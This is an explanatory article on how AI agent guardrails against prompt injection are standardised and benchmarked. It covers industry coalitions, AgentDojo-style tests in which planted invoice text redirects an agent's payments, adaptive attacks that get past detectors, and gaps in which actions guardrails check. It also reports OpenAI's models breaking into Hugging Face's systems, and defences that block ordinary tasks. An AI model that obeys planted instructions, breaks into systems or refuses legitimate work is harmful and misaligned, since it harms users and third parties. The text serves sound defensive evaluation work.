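Suppose a small firm's written policy forbids its AI agent to pay a new account without a manager's approval. In Red Hat's initial design, a policy mapper extracts the risks from the policy and matches them to entries in IBM's Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. A scenario generator then chooses tests based on what the agent can do. One test might present an invoice with a changed account number. Existing red-teaming and evaluation tools run the tests on synthetic data, and a recommender suggests fixes for the failures, starting with guardrails. The firm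 applies a fix and runs the tests again.

This approach handles varying policies better than a single ranking could. It also leaves a record linking each guardrail to the rule it is supposed to enforce, which auditors currently find hard to reconstruct. But the tests can be only as complete as the policy and the catalogue behind them. If nobody has written down that the assistant must not forward private letters, the mapper may produce no test for it. Using the Risk Atlas also gives considerable influence to IBM, which owns Red Hat. A household has no policy document. It could borrow one if someone published a sensible policy for home assistants, but Red Hat designed asago for companies deploying agents.

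Red Hat says the project is in its early stages. Developers can already try the policy mapping and midojo, a separate framework for testing agents against prompt injection, but the full process for getting from a policy to a recommended guardrail is still only planned.

### Can companies set standards for what they sell?

The bodies that now write guidance on agent security consist largely of companies with products in the field, whereas NIST did not enter a cipher of its own in the AES competition. Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024 with 13 other founders, among them Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. It operates under OASIS Open, an international standards consortium, according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024). Six of the founders were premier sponsors, according to Neowin's *Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google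 and others form Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*. Staff from IBM and Anthropic chair the technical steering committee, according to CoSAI's project page. From the start, experts interviewed for ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety* wanted the coalition to work openly.

The Coalition has published guidance and, on its first anniversary, principles for agents. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* lists strict permissions for a specific purpose, defences that fail in predictable ways, and real-time monitoring. The bill-paying assistant would be safer if its developer followed these principles, but they are general enough that nearly every vendor could claim to meet them.

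Eight of the Coalition's 14 founders also appear on NVIDIA's list of partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA launched the Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open-weight model because closed tools had blocked part of the work, and NVIDIA presented this as a reason to develop security tools in the open. The Alliance began with 37 partners, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) put the number at more than 120 two weeks later.

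NVIDIA's founding statement illustrates the conflict of interest. Most of the contributions it describes are the members' own projects. NVIDIA offers a framework for building agents, Microsoft a system for finding software bugs, IBM and Red Hat signed patches, and SpaceXAI its coding agent. A member has little reason to propose a test that its own product would fail. In the same document, NVIDIA asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and it sells the chips that such models run on. These interests don't show that the tools are poor. Companies that build agents also know more than most outsiders about how agents fail, and a standards group without them could easily recommend something unworkable.

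Some members and observers openly say that another motive is to act before governments regulate. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu for *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that lawmakers were discussing new rules and that NVIDIA wanted "to get ahead of the conversation". In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills, says many such initiatives are trying to establish industry standards before governments step in. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, says in the same article that the industry needs agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. Companies that might have to pay under such rules have a reason to prefer technical guidance.

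OWASP's history shows that commercial influence is a real danger and that a community can correct it. In April 2017 the organisation published a draft of its Top 10 for web applications with a new category, "insufficient attack protection". Critics pointed out that the suggestion had come from Contrast Security, which sold such protection and whose co-founder had long helped write the list. After the protests, OWASP rejected the draft and appointed new project leaders. They gathered data from more than 40 security firms, surveyed over 500 people, and left the category out of the final list, published in November. The correction worked because the draft was public, critics could see where the proposal had come from, and OWASP could change the people in charge.

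### What a neutral foundation can and can't offer

Defenders of industry standards argue that a foundation can prevent this kind of capture. NVIDIA transferred the Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026, about five weeks after its launch. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) had already described the foundation's role as "a neutral home where organizations that also compete can collaborate". Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reports that the new governance should support work across vendors, platforms and industries.

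The transfer makes competitors more likely to contribute code, because NVIDIA can't change the terms alone, and means the project can continue if NVIDIA loses interest. The Linux Foundation, rather than NVIDIA, now decides which applicants may join. According to Weatherford, "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were waiting for its approval in October. GitLab announced on 19 October, in *Building AI security in the open* (2026), that it had joined.

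How far the neutrality extends depends on who votes. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes the Alliance's aims and invites organisations to join, but gives no voting rules. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body whose work the Alliance builds on, is a useful comparison. Under a 2024 version of OpenSSF's charter, premier members appoint representatives to the governing board, general members elect theirs, and associate members share one. The chair of the technical committee also has a seat. Members' representatives act for their organisations, which can replace them. Board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise, and guests can't vote.

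Such a board controls money more directly than code. The Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which covers another of its groups, defines the fund's purpose as raising and spending money to support technical projects. Foundations commonly leave technical decisions to the engineers on each project, which makes it harder for a sponsor to buy a particular change to the code. But the board can still influence which projects have paid staff and which depend on volunteers.

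Much of the money comes from AI companies. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Having several rival donors makes the foundation less dependent on any one of them, but the donors share some interests, including light regulation and guardrails that don't make agents tedious to use. A board on which vendors check each other is therefore neutral between vendors but may still favor them over the people who use their products.

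The foundation is also not neutral on open-weight models, which divide the companies. It signed an industry letter in July that argued for them, and repeated the argument in its statement on joining the Alliance. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company stayed out because of concern about the weaponisation of such models. Google, Meta and OpenAI were not on the Alliance's list in October either, although all three had signed the letter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI, so they evidently don't object to joint security work in general. Because the Alliance combines security tools with a campaign for open weights, a company that disagrees with the campaign has a reason to stay away from the tools. The missing companies also make some of the most widely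 used agents, so their defaults protect or expose many people.

Individual users are largely absent. The Alliance invites industry, researchers and government partners, and its big member companies use agents as well as sell them. But nobody on its published list obviously represents a person with one assistant and a bank account. That person may comment on a draft on GitHub, but the free-rider problem discourages this, as it does audits. The bodies could partly fill the gap by paying a consumer organisation to take part or by testing drafts on ordinary users. In 2020 the IETF's oversight board advised its engineers to favour end users when their interests conflict with those of others. Such advice is easy to adopt, but somebody still has to find out what users' interests are.

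NIST's record suggests that public attempts to break a standard protect users better than the reputation of its host. In 2006, five years after approving AES, NIST approved a set of random-number generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG, which had not gone through an open competition. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the design could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after leaked documents pointed to the involvement of the US National Security Agency. NIST hosted both standards and had no product to sell in either case, but only AES had capable rivals trying to find a flaw and a record of how NIST answered them.

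### No approved set of guardrails so far

By October 2026, none of these bodies had named a set of guardrails that it considered safe for general use. The Alliance's goal came closest. It wants to build a shared "open defensive stack" that includes guardrails, but it announced no reference architecture or release schedule at its launch. In early September its home page listed one request for comments (the incident-sharing proposal) and no approved products. Foundations have accepted individual projects, such as the sandboxing tool OpenSandbox, but acceptance means only that a foundation is willing to host a project, not that it has compared the project with its rivals and found it the most secure.

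Having so many groups issue guidance makes it harder to settle on a standard. According to MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization*, eight initiatives agreed in April 2026 to coordinate their work because practitioners faced overlapping recommendations and inconsistent terms. The eight include NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI, the Cloud Security Alliance and two OWASP projects. The coordination is light, and each initiative keeps its full independence. This should reduce duplication, but if two initiatives make incompatible recommendations, neither has to change its own.

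A body made up of competitors also has good reasons to avoid naming products. Any choice would offend the members whose products were left out, and the body might share the blame if an approved guardrail failed. Members could more easily agree on narrow requirements that anyone can test, such as requiring a policy engine to block every action when it has no rules loaded. Microsoft's toolkit would fail that requirement in its default mode but could pass in strict mode. Casual users would still need someone to run the tests and publish the results by product name, but the members would not have to vote on whose product is best.

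## What do guardrail benchmarks measure?

A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test cases or tasks with a scoring rule. Most guardrail benchmarks are one of two kinds. In the simpler kind, testers collect texts known to be either attacks or harmless, give them to the guardrail one at a time, and count its mistakes. In the other kind, they attach the guardrail to an agent in a simulated inbox or bank, let the agent work, and then check what it did, such as where it sent money. A guardrail can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

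### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

Suppose testers give a guardrail 100 emails with planted instructions and 100 harmless emails. It flags 90 of the attacks and 20 of the harmless emails. Four measures describe the result:

- Recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
- Precision = attacks flagged ÷ everything flagged = 90 ÷ 110 = 82%
- False positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%
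- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.86

Recall falls when the guardrail misses attacks, and the false positive rate rises when it flags legitimate work. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low. A guardrail that flagged only one email, correctly, would have perfect precision but a recall of about 0.01, so its F1 would be only 0.02.

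F1 is convenient for ranking, but it means little without a baseline. A guardrail that flagged all 200 emails would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67, even though it couldn't tell attacks from ordinary mail. F1 also doesn't reflect how much each kind of mistake harms the owner.

Tests of a whole agent use two other measures:

attack success rate = attempts that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts

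task completion rate = tasks the agent completes correctly ÷ all tasks in the test

Testers need both, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Both also depend on the agent, not just the guardrail. An attack can get past the guardrail and still fail because the agent carries it out badly. For simulated household robots, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately reports how often the guardrail lets a harmful instruction through (the bypass rate) and how often the harm then happens (the hazard success rate). For harmless instructions, it reports the false positive rate and task completion. It also measures how much the guardrail slows the robot down. None of the six guardrails tested was best on every measure.

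### Mozilla.ai's test of open guardrails

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, published by Mozilla.ai, is an example of the first kind of test. Mozilla.ai ran ten open prompt injection detectors through any-guardrail, its common interface, so that each received the same examples in the same way. All ten are fairly small models that only output a label. Mozilla.ai argues that attackers can't jailbreak such models the way they can a chatbot, though other attacks may still fool them.

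The attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in realistic material. Mozilla.ai used 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables, and left out BIPIA's other sections because they depended on older code that was hard to run. The email and table sets contain only attacks, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from a separate collection, WildGuardMix, and used the same harmless prompts in both tests. The last column below is an estimate of each detector's false positive rate, calculated from its email results.

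| Detector | Emails: precision / recall / F1 | Tables: precision / recall / F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.79 / 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.94 / 0.91 | 26% |
| Sentinel | 0.93 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.35 / 0.02 / 0.03 | 6% |
| Deepset | 0.64 / 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 1.00 / 0.87 | 56% |
| Jasper (Deberta) | 0.64 / 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 1.00 / 0.88 | 56% |
| Jasper (Gelectra) | 0.63 / 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 1.00 / 0.87 | 59% |
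| Pangolin | 0.68 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.80 | 32% |
| Harm Guard | 0.98 / 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.09 / 0.17 | 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.70 / 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.04 / 0.07 | 25% |
| ProtectAI Small | 0.42 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 23% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.41 / 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 3% |

On emails, Sentinel scored slightly higher than PIGuard, with an F1 of 0.87 against 0.86. On tables, PIGuard rose to 0.91, while Sentinel fell to 0.03 because it missed 98% of the attacks. An invoice could easily arrive in either form, but the email results alone gave no reason to expect Sentinel's drop on tables.

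Several of the respectable scores look worse when compared with flagging every prompt, which would earn an F1 of 0.67 on the email test and 0.80 on the table test, where attacks outnumber harmless prompts two to one. Pangolin got exactly those scores. Deepset and the two Jasper models caught nearly every attack but also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts.

PIGuard's precision was higher on tables than on emails because the table test had twice as many attacks to find. Both tests used the same harmless prompts, so PIGuard raised the same false alarms in each.

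Mozilla.ai also tested whether open models can check an agent's tool calls. For preventing a diverted payment, this matters more than whether they can spot a suspicious email. The test used 13,054 examples from HammerBench, each with a user's request, the available tools and the agent's call. Some calls were correct, while others were faulty or irrelevant. Two general-purpose judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, judged whether each call used a tool that existed, suited the request and included enough information to run.

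GLIDER and FlowJudge both did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.09. With three worked examples, FlowJudge's F1 rose to 0.50. The examples didn't help GLIDER, which judged them instead of the calls it was supposed to judge.

FlowJudge was also inconsistent. Mozilla.ai ran it three times on the same calls and compared the verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of runs scored 0.26, 0.27 and 0.27. In one call, an agent correctly looked up a traffic violation and deserved the top score of 2, but FlowJudge gave it 1, 2 and 1. Two of its explanations contradicted each other about whether the call had all the information it needed.

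Mozilla.ai acknowledges that neither judge was designed for tool calls. Newer guardrail models have also come out since the test. The result is still useful to a developer considering putting a general-purpose judge in front of a payment tool. The three runs had nearly identical overall scores, so a single run would have hidden the inconsistency.

### What the scores mean when attacks are rare

Half of the examples in Mozilla.ai's email test were attacks. Very few people's inboxes contain such a high share of attacks, and precision depends heavily on that share.

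In the email test, PIGuard wrongly flagged about 25.5% of harmless prompts, a rate calculated from its published figures. It caught 96% of 11,250 attacks, or 10,800. Its precision was 0.79, meaning that 79% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, so it must have flagged about 13,671 prompts in all. About 2,871 of those were harmless, out of 11,248 harmless prompts in the test. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be up to about a percentage point higher or lower. The table results imply almost the same rate, 25.7%, as expected.

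Now suppose that PIGuard checks 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. It would catch 96 of them and also flag about 25,500 harmless messages. Only one alarm in about 267 would be real, so its precision would fall from 79% to 0.4%, although the detector itself is exactly the same. In general,

precision = recall × share of attacks ÷ (recall × share of attacks + false positive rate × share of harmless messages).

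For half of the alarms to be real at this recall, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 250, to about 0.1%. Sentinel would catch 82 of the 100 attacks and flag about 6,200 harmless messages, while Harm Guard would catch 46 and flag roughly 900. An owner might reasonably prefer either of them to PIGuard, even though Harm Guard has a much lower F1.

The cost formula from the AES comparison makes the choice more concrete. Suppose the owner of the bill-paying assistant receives 10,000 emails a year. Two are attacks that would each cost $5,000, and each false alarm takes $5 worth of the owner's time. PIGuard would prevent an expected loss of $9,600, but its false alarms, about 2,550 of them, would cost $12,750, so the owner would be better off without it.

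The harmless sample behind these figures came from WildGuardMix, which consists of prompts for chatbots rather than ordinary email. Some of its harmless prompts were written to resemble jailbreaks, so PIGuard may well raise fewer false alarms about a dentist's reminder or a school newsletter. It could also raise more, since ordinary emails are full of requests and instructions.

The mismatch also means that a detector could have earned a good score partly by reacting to format, since the attacks were emails and tables and the harmless examples were neither. Running the detectors on the same emails without the planted instructions would have ruled this out. The 25.5% figure is a reason to test PIGuard on real mail, but until someone does, it shouldn't be taken as a forecast of how PIGuard would perform there.

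### Following an agent through a task

A detector's errors matter only if a false alarm stops the agent from doing something useful or the agent acts on an attack the detector missed. Testers have to run the agent to see whether either happens. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark for this purpose. It has four simulated environments, which NIST lists as Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking.

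One of the banking tasks closely resembles the plumber's invoice. The agent has a simulated bank account, a set of files, and tools for reading the files and sending money. Its user task is to pay the bill in a particular file. The benchmark also has an injection task, which is what the attacker wants. Here, it might be to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

The software plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly control and the agent will read while doing its job, such as the bill. Debenedetti and colleagues found such places by recording a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Once the text is planted, the agent works as it normally would, and its tool calls change the simulated account.

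When the agent finishes, two short programs inspect the account. One checks whether the agent paid the right bill, and the other checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment produces 40 × 6 cases for Workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for Travel and 16 × 9 for Banking, or 629 in total. Debenedetti and colleagues report three scores:

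- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The second score can reveal harm that the third misses. If the planted text confuses the assistant so much that it pays nobody, the plumber goes unpaid even though the attacker gets no money.

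The paper tested models from 2024 that developers have since replaced, but its results still show how the measures interact. Without a guardrail, the strongest single attack succeeded against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Adding a detector that examined the result of every tool call reduced this to about 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The detector came from ProtectAI and appears to be the one Mozilla.ai lists as ProtectAI v2, with an implied false positive rate of about 25%.

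A false positive rate like that compounds over a task, because this detector stopped the task as soon as it flagged anything, and some AgentDojo tasks need up to 18 tool calls. If a detector wrongly flags a quarter of harmless results, and each check is independent, an agent that reads five harmless results will get through all of them only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

Another defence made the agent choose which tools it needed before it read anything from outside. An agent that only had to summarise emails would then have no way to send one. The defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5% without the detector's false alarms. But in 17% of the test cases, such as paying a bill, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

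A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that an agent is well protected. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they accepted them. The average can also hide large differences. Against GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, but one of the travel attacks never succeeded. That attack needed two separate actions, and the agent often completed only one. The scoring counts this as a failure for the attacker, even if the completed action was the more harmful of the two.

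Results can also depend on who runs the benchmark. Inspect Evals, a public collection that Britain's AI Security Institute helped to create, has its own implementation of *AgentDojo*. With the same version of GPT-4o and the same type of attack, the attack success rate was 31.4% on this implementation and 47.7% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Benign utility was almost identical, at 68.8% and 69.1%. The Inspect Evals implementation uses a later version of the tasks, which probably explains some of the gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two attack success rates were much closer, at 8.5% and 7.3%. A developer who tested a guardrail with GPT-4o on Inspect Evals and compared the result with the leaderboard's baseline could report an improvement of 16 percentage points even if the guardrail had no effect.

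AgentDojo has also grown. The default set on Inspect Evals now includes tasks in which the agent can use a computer terminal, and pairing tasks in the same way produces 1,014 cases. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it to change, with others adding new attacks aimed at particular defences, because a guardrail that blocks a fixed list of attacks may not block new ones.

### Turning an agent's actions into labelled examples

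Running whole agents is slow, and when an attack fails, it can be hard to tell which part of the system stopped it. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of test in *ToolSafe*. They recorded agents running on AgentDojo and other benchmarks, split the logs into steps, and labelled each tool call as safe, unsafe or, on some benchmarks, controversial. The guardrail is given everything up to that point and has to judge the next call before it runs.

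The results depended heavily on where the danger came from. On steps from AgentHarm, in which users themselves make harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 86.27 out of 100. On the AgentDojo steps, where the user's request is innocent but someone else has planted an attack, its F1 was 3.23 and it caught only 1.7% of the unsafe calls. Qwen3Guard was also the strong performer in Wu and colleagues' test of harmful prompts, so a high score on harmful prompts evidently doesn't mean a guardrail will catch unsafe calls when planted text has redirected the agent.

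The same test shows why accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be a poor measure. Qwen3Guard's accuracy on the AgentDojo steps was 70.6%, but a guardrail that never flagged anything would have scored 71.1%, because 868 of the 1,220 steps were safe. GPT-4o, used as a guardrail, caught every unsafe step, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

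Mou and colleagues trained their own guardrail, TS-Guard, which had an F1 of 86.18 on the AgentDojo steps. They chose the labels and trained the model on the same kinds of step, so an independent test would be more convincing. They also connected TS-Guard to working agents. When it flagged a call, they sent its feedback to the agent so that the agent could try something else, rather than stopping the task. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average. Agents under attack also completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks, an effect that a test on labelled steps alone could not have shown.

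### Testing on production platforms

AgentDojo runs agents in software written for research, but developers usually build agents on an existing framework. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on three platforms that companies use: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara. The benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars, finance and customer service. In each one, the agent must give a correct answer and make the right tool calls in the right order.

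The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 74.8 out of 100 on Vectara. Changing the platform usually changed scores by only a few points. Task length had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 82.3 on tasks with one round of tool calls to 51.2 on tasks with seven. The stronger models most often failed by skipping a call they should have made, such as checking the calendar for conflicts before adding a meeting.

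Naik and colleagues then added three guardrails on LlamaIndex to check whether a call had valid inputs, whether the agent had skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call was relevant. With the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had previously failed and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. That is a clear benefit with very little harm, but it is mostly evidence about reliability. Nothing adversarial happens in 398 of the 580 scenarios, and the rest include overlong data and error messages as well as prompt injection. None of the three guardrails checks specifically for planted instructions.

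The reported false positive rate of 0.5% counts only the 2 broken scenarios, so it differs from the false positive rate used for detectors. When a guardrail flagged a call, the agent could revise its plan and try again up to twice. A false alarm that the agent recovered from would not have counted, so the rate of false alarms could be much higher than 0.5%.

An independent repeat would also be useful. Seven of the eight authors work for Vectara, which sells one of the three platforms. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped write the scenarios, graded the results and powered the guardrails, so the guardrails may have steered agents towards answers that the model would grade highly. Naik and colleagues did check its grades against human judgement in 60 cases, and the two agreed in 56.

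### Testing whether a guardrail follows a written policy

Some guardrails, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take their rules from the user, so a benchmark for them has to measure whether they apply rules they have just been given. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations, containing 61,699 different rules in all. The guardrail reads a conversation and a policy and must list every rule the conversation violates.

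The policies have three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each rule stands alone, such as "never pay a new account". The second level adds exceptions and conditions. An owner might allow payments to a new account if it belongs to the landlord, but require confirmation of any payment above 500 euros. The third level expresses similar rules in an invented vocabulary that the policy defines, so that a model can't rely on what it already associates with "fraud" or "privacy".

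The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, found exactly the right set of rules. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score in the study.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
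| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact match is a severe standard. A first-level policy has about 16 rules, and a guardrail that judged each one correctly 96% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in only 52% of cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a disagreement rate:

disagreement = (rules wrongly listed + rules wrongly left out) ÷ all rules on either the guardrail's list or the correct list.

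If six rules were violated and the guardrail listed five of them plus one wrong rule, the disagreement would be 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. GPT-5.5's disagreement rate was 10.3% at the first level, so its lists were usually close. The open-weight model's rate rose from 18.0% at the first level to 52.3% at the second, so strict scoring doesn't explain its 2.0% exact-match score at the second level.

The open-weight model recovered most of its second-level score when it judged one rule at a time, with any related exceptions already resolved for it. This suggests that a developer could get much better results from the same free model by splitting up the policy, though this would take roughly 29 checks per conversation instead of one. The gain was much smaller with the invented vocabulary.

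Zhang and colleagues used language models to write the conversations and policies and to choose the correct answers, though human experts agreed with over 90% of a sample. The benchmark contains no tool calls, so a perfect score would show only that a guardrail can apply a complicated policy to a conversation. Judging a payment requires that ability but is a different task.

### Finding out which actions a guardrail sees

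All of these tests assume that the guardrail checks the relevant text or action. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured whether it does. They identified 15 paths by which an agent can act on the world and eight system setups, ranging from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. For each combination of path and setup, they worked out whether the control would check the action.

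The simplest gateway between the agent and its tools checks only one of the 15 paths. A more thorough gateway checks three, and controls inside the agent's own software check five. A control in the kernel could check 13, but it detects low-level events, such as a program opening a file, and can't link them to a tool call or user request. Every control outside the kernel misses the same five paths, so a developer can't cover them by combining those controls. Coverage of some of the remaining paths depends on how the developer has configured the system.

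Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions on real systems and compared each control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. One setup combined an agent's built-in permission checks with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway. These controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. Microsoft's description of a policy engine that intercepts every action before execution is therefore true only of actions that pass through the engine. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, also checked seven of the 15 actions, but none of the tool calls. Together, the two setups would have covered 14 actions by these counts, although nobody ran that combination.

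The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 rest on analysis of the designs. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a control makes the right decision, but it limits how many attacks even a good detector can stop. If a guardrail catches 96% of the attacks it examines but examines only seven of 15 actions, and attacks are spread evenly across all 15, it will stop at most 45% of them. Toyoda and colleagues have released their software so that developers can publish which paths their products check and outsiders can repeat the measurement.

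## When does a good benchmark score mislead?

A guardrail can score very well in an honest test and still protect its owner badly. The testers may have chosen all the attacks in advance or used too few cases. They may sell the guardrail, or have trained it on examples much like those in the test. The owner may also run it with a different agent, or on different documents, than the testers did.

### Attacks that never change

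In a static test, the testers choose the attacks in advance, while in an adaptive test, the attacker responds to the guardrail and tries again. Real attackers can also adapt if they can see which attempts work. For example, someone who plants false invoices can tell which ones worked from the payments that arrive.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive tests on ten defences and five models. Its main results cover 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, from three of AgentDojo's simulated environments (Banking, Slack and Travel). The static test used AgentDojo's built-in attack. In the adaptive test, a language model wrote new text to plant and revised it over six rounds, based on how often it had succeeded. The model had a general description of the kinds of defence that exist but wasn't told which one it faced.

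The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against four of the defences. PIGuard and ProtectAI are detectors like those in Mozilla.ai's test. DataFilter is a language model that removes planted instructions. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls from the user's request and checks any departure from the plan.

| Defence | Agent's model | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
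| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| DRIFT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had the best static result of the four but only the third-best adaptive result. Someone choosing by static scores would have preferred it to DRIFT, which let through less than a quarter as many adaptive attacks. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer models tend to resist attacks better. When PIGuard protected an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8.2% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

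A low success rate for static attacks may also have little to do with the guardrail. The static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only one of 389 cases (0.3%) with no defence, so a guardrail that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly on that agent.

Some defences block attacks in ways that also stop the agent from doing its ordinary work. Adding DRIFT to Claude Haiku 4.5 cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70.2% to 45.6% (from 40 of 57 tasks to 26), with no measurable gain against the static attack. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, PIGuard cut the share from 89.5% to 54.4%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that many defences appeared effective because they suppressed outside information, and the benchmarks rarely included tasks that depended on it.

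The success rate also depends on how much the user lets the document decide. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything. The published rates imply about 31% when the user asked the agent to pay a bill but left the payee and amount to the file, as the owner of the bill-paying assistant does. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked, the attacks succeeded in 13 of 24 cases (54.2%), which is a small sample.

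Defences that track where information came from held up better. ROPE, for example, blocks a sensitive action if a value such as an account number came from untrusted content rather than the user. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL, which also tracks sources, was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

A second study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested seven existing defences on two small open-weight models. On one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PIGuard's worst result was 5.7% under static attacks and 50% under adaptive ones. The static figure comes from 420 cases, while the adaptive figure comes from 40 that the researchers chose because simple attacks already worked on the undefended agent. The choice of cases may therefore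 explain some of the increase.

A comparison on the same 40 cases avoids this problem. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 23 of them without a defence and in 20 with PIGuard, a difference that could easily be chance. PIGuard cut the average success rate of static attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%, but it showed no visible benefit across all six adaptive attacks, where the average was 32.1% without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard.

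### Does the attacker learn, or just get more tries?

An attacker with more attempts could succeed more often by luck alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separated the effect of luck from the effect of learning. It tested models without a separate guardrail, so the results don't rank guardrails, but the method would work for them too.

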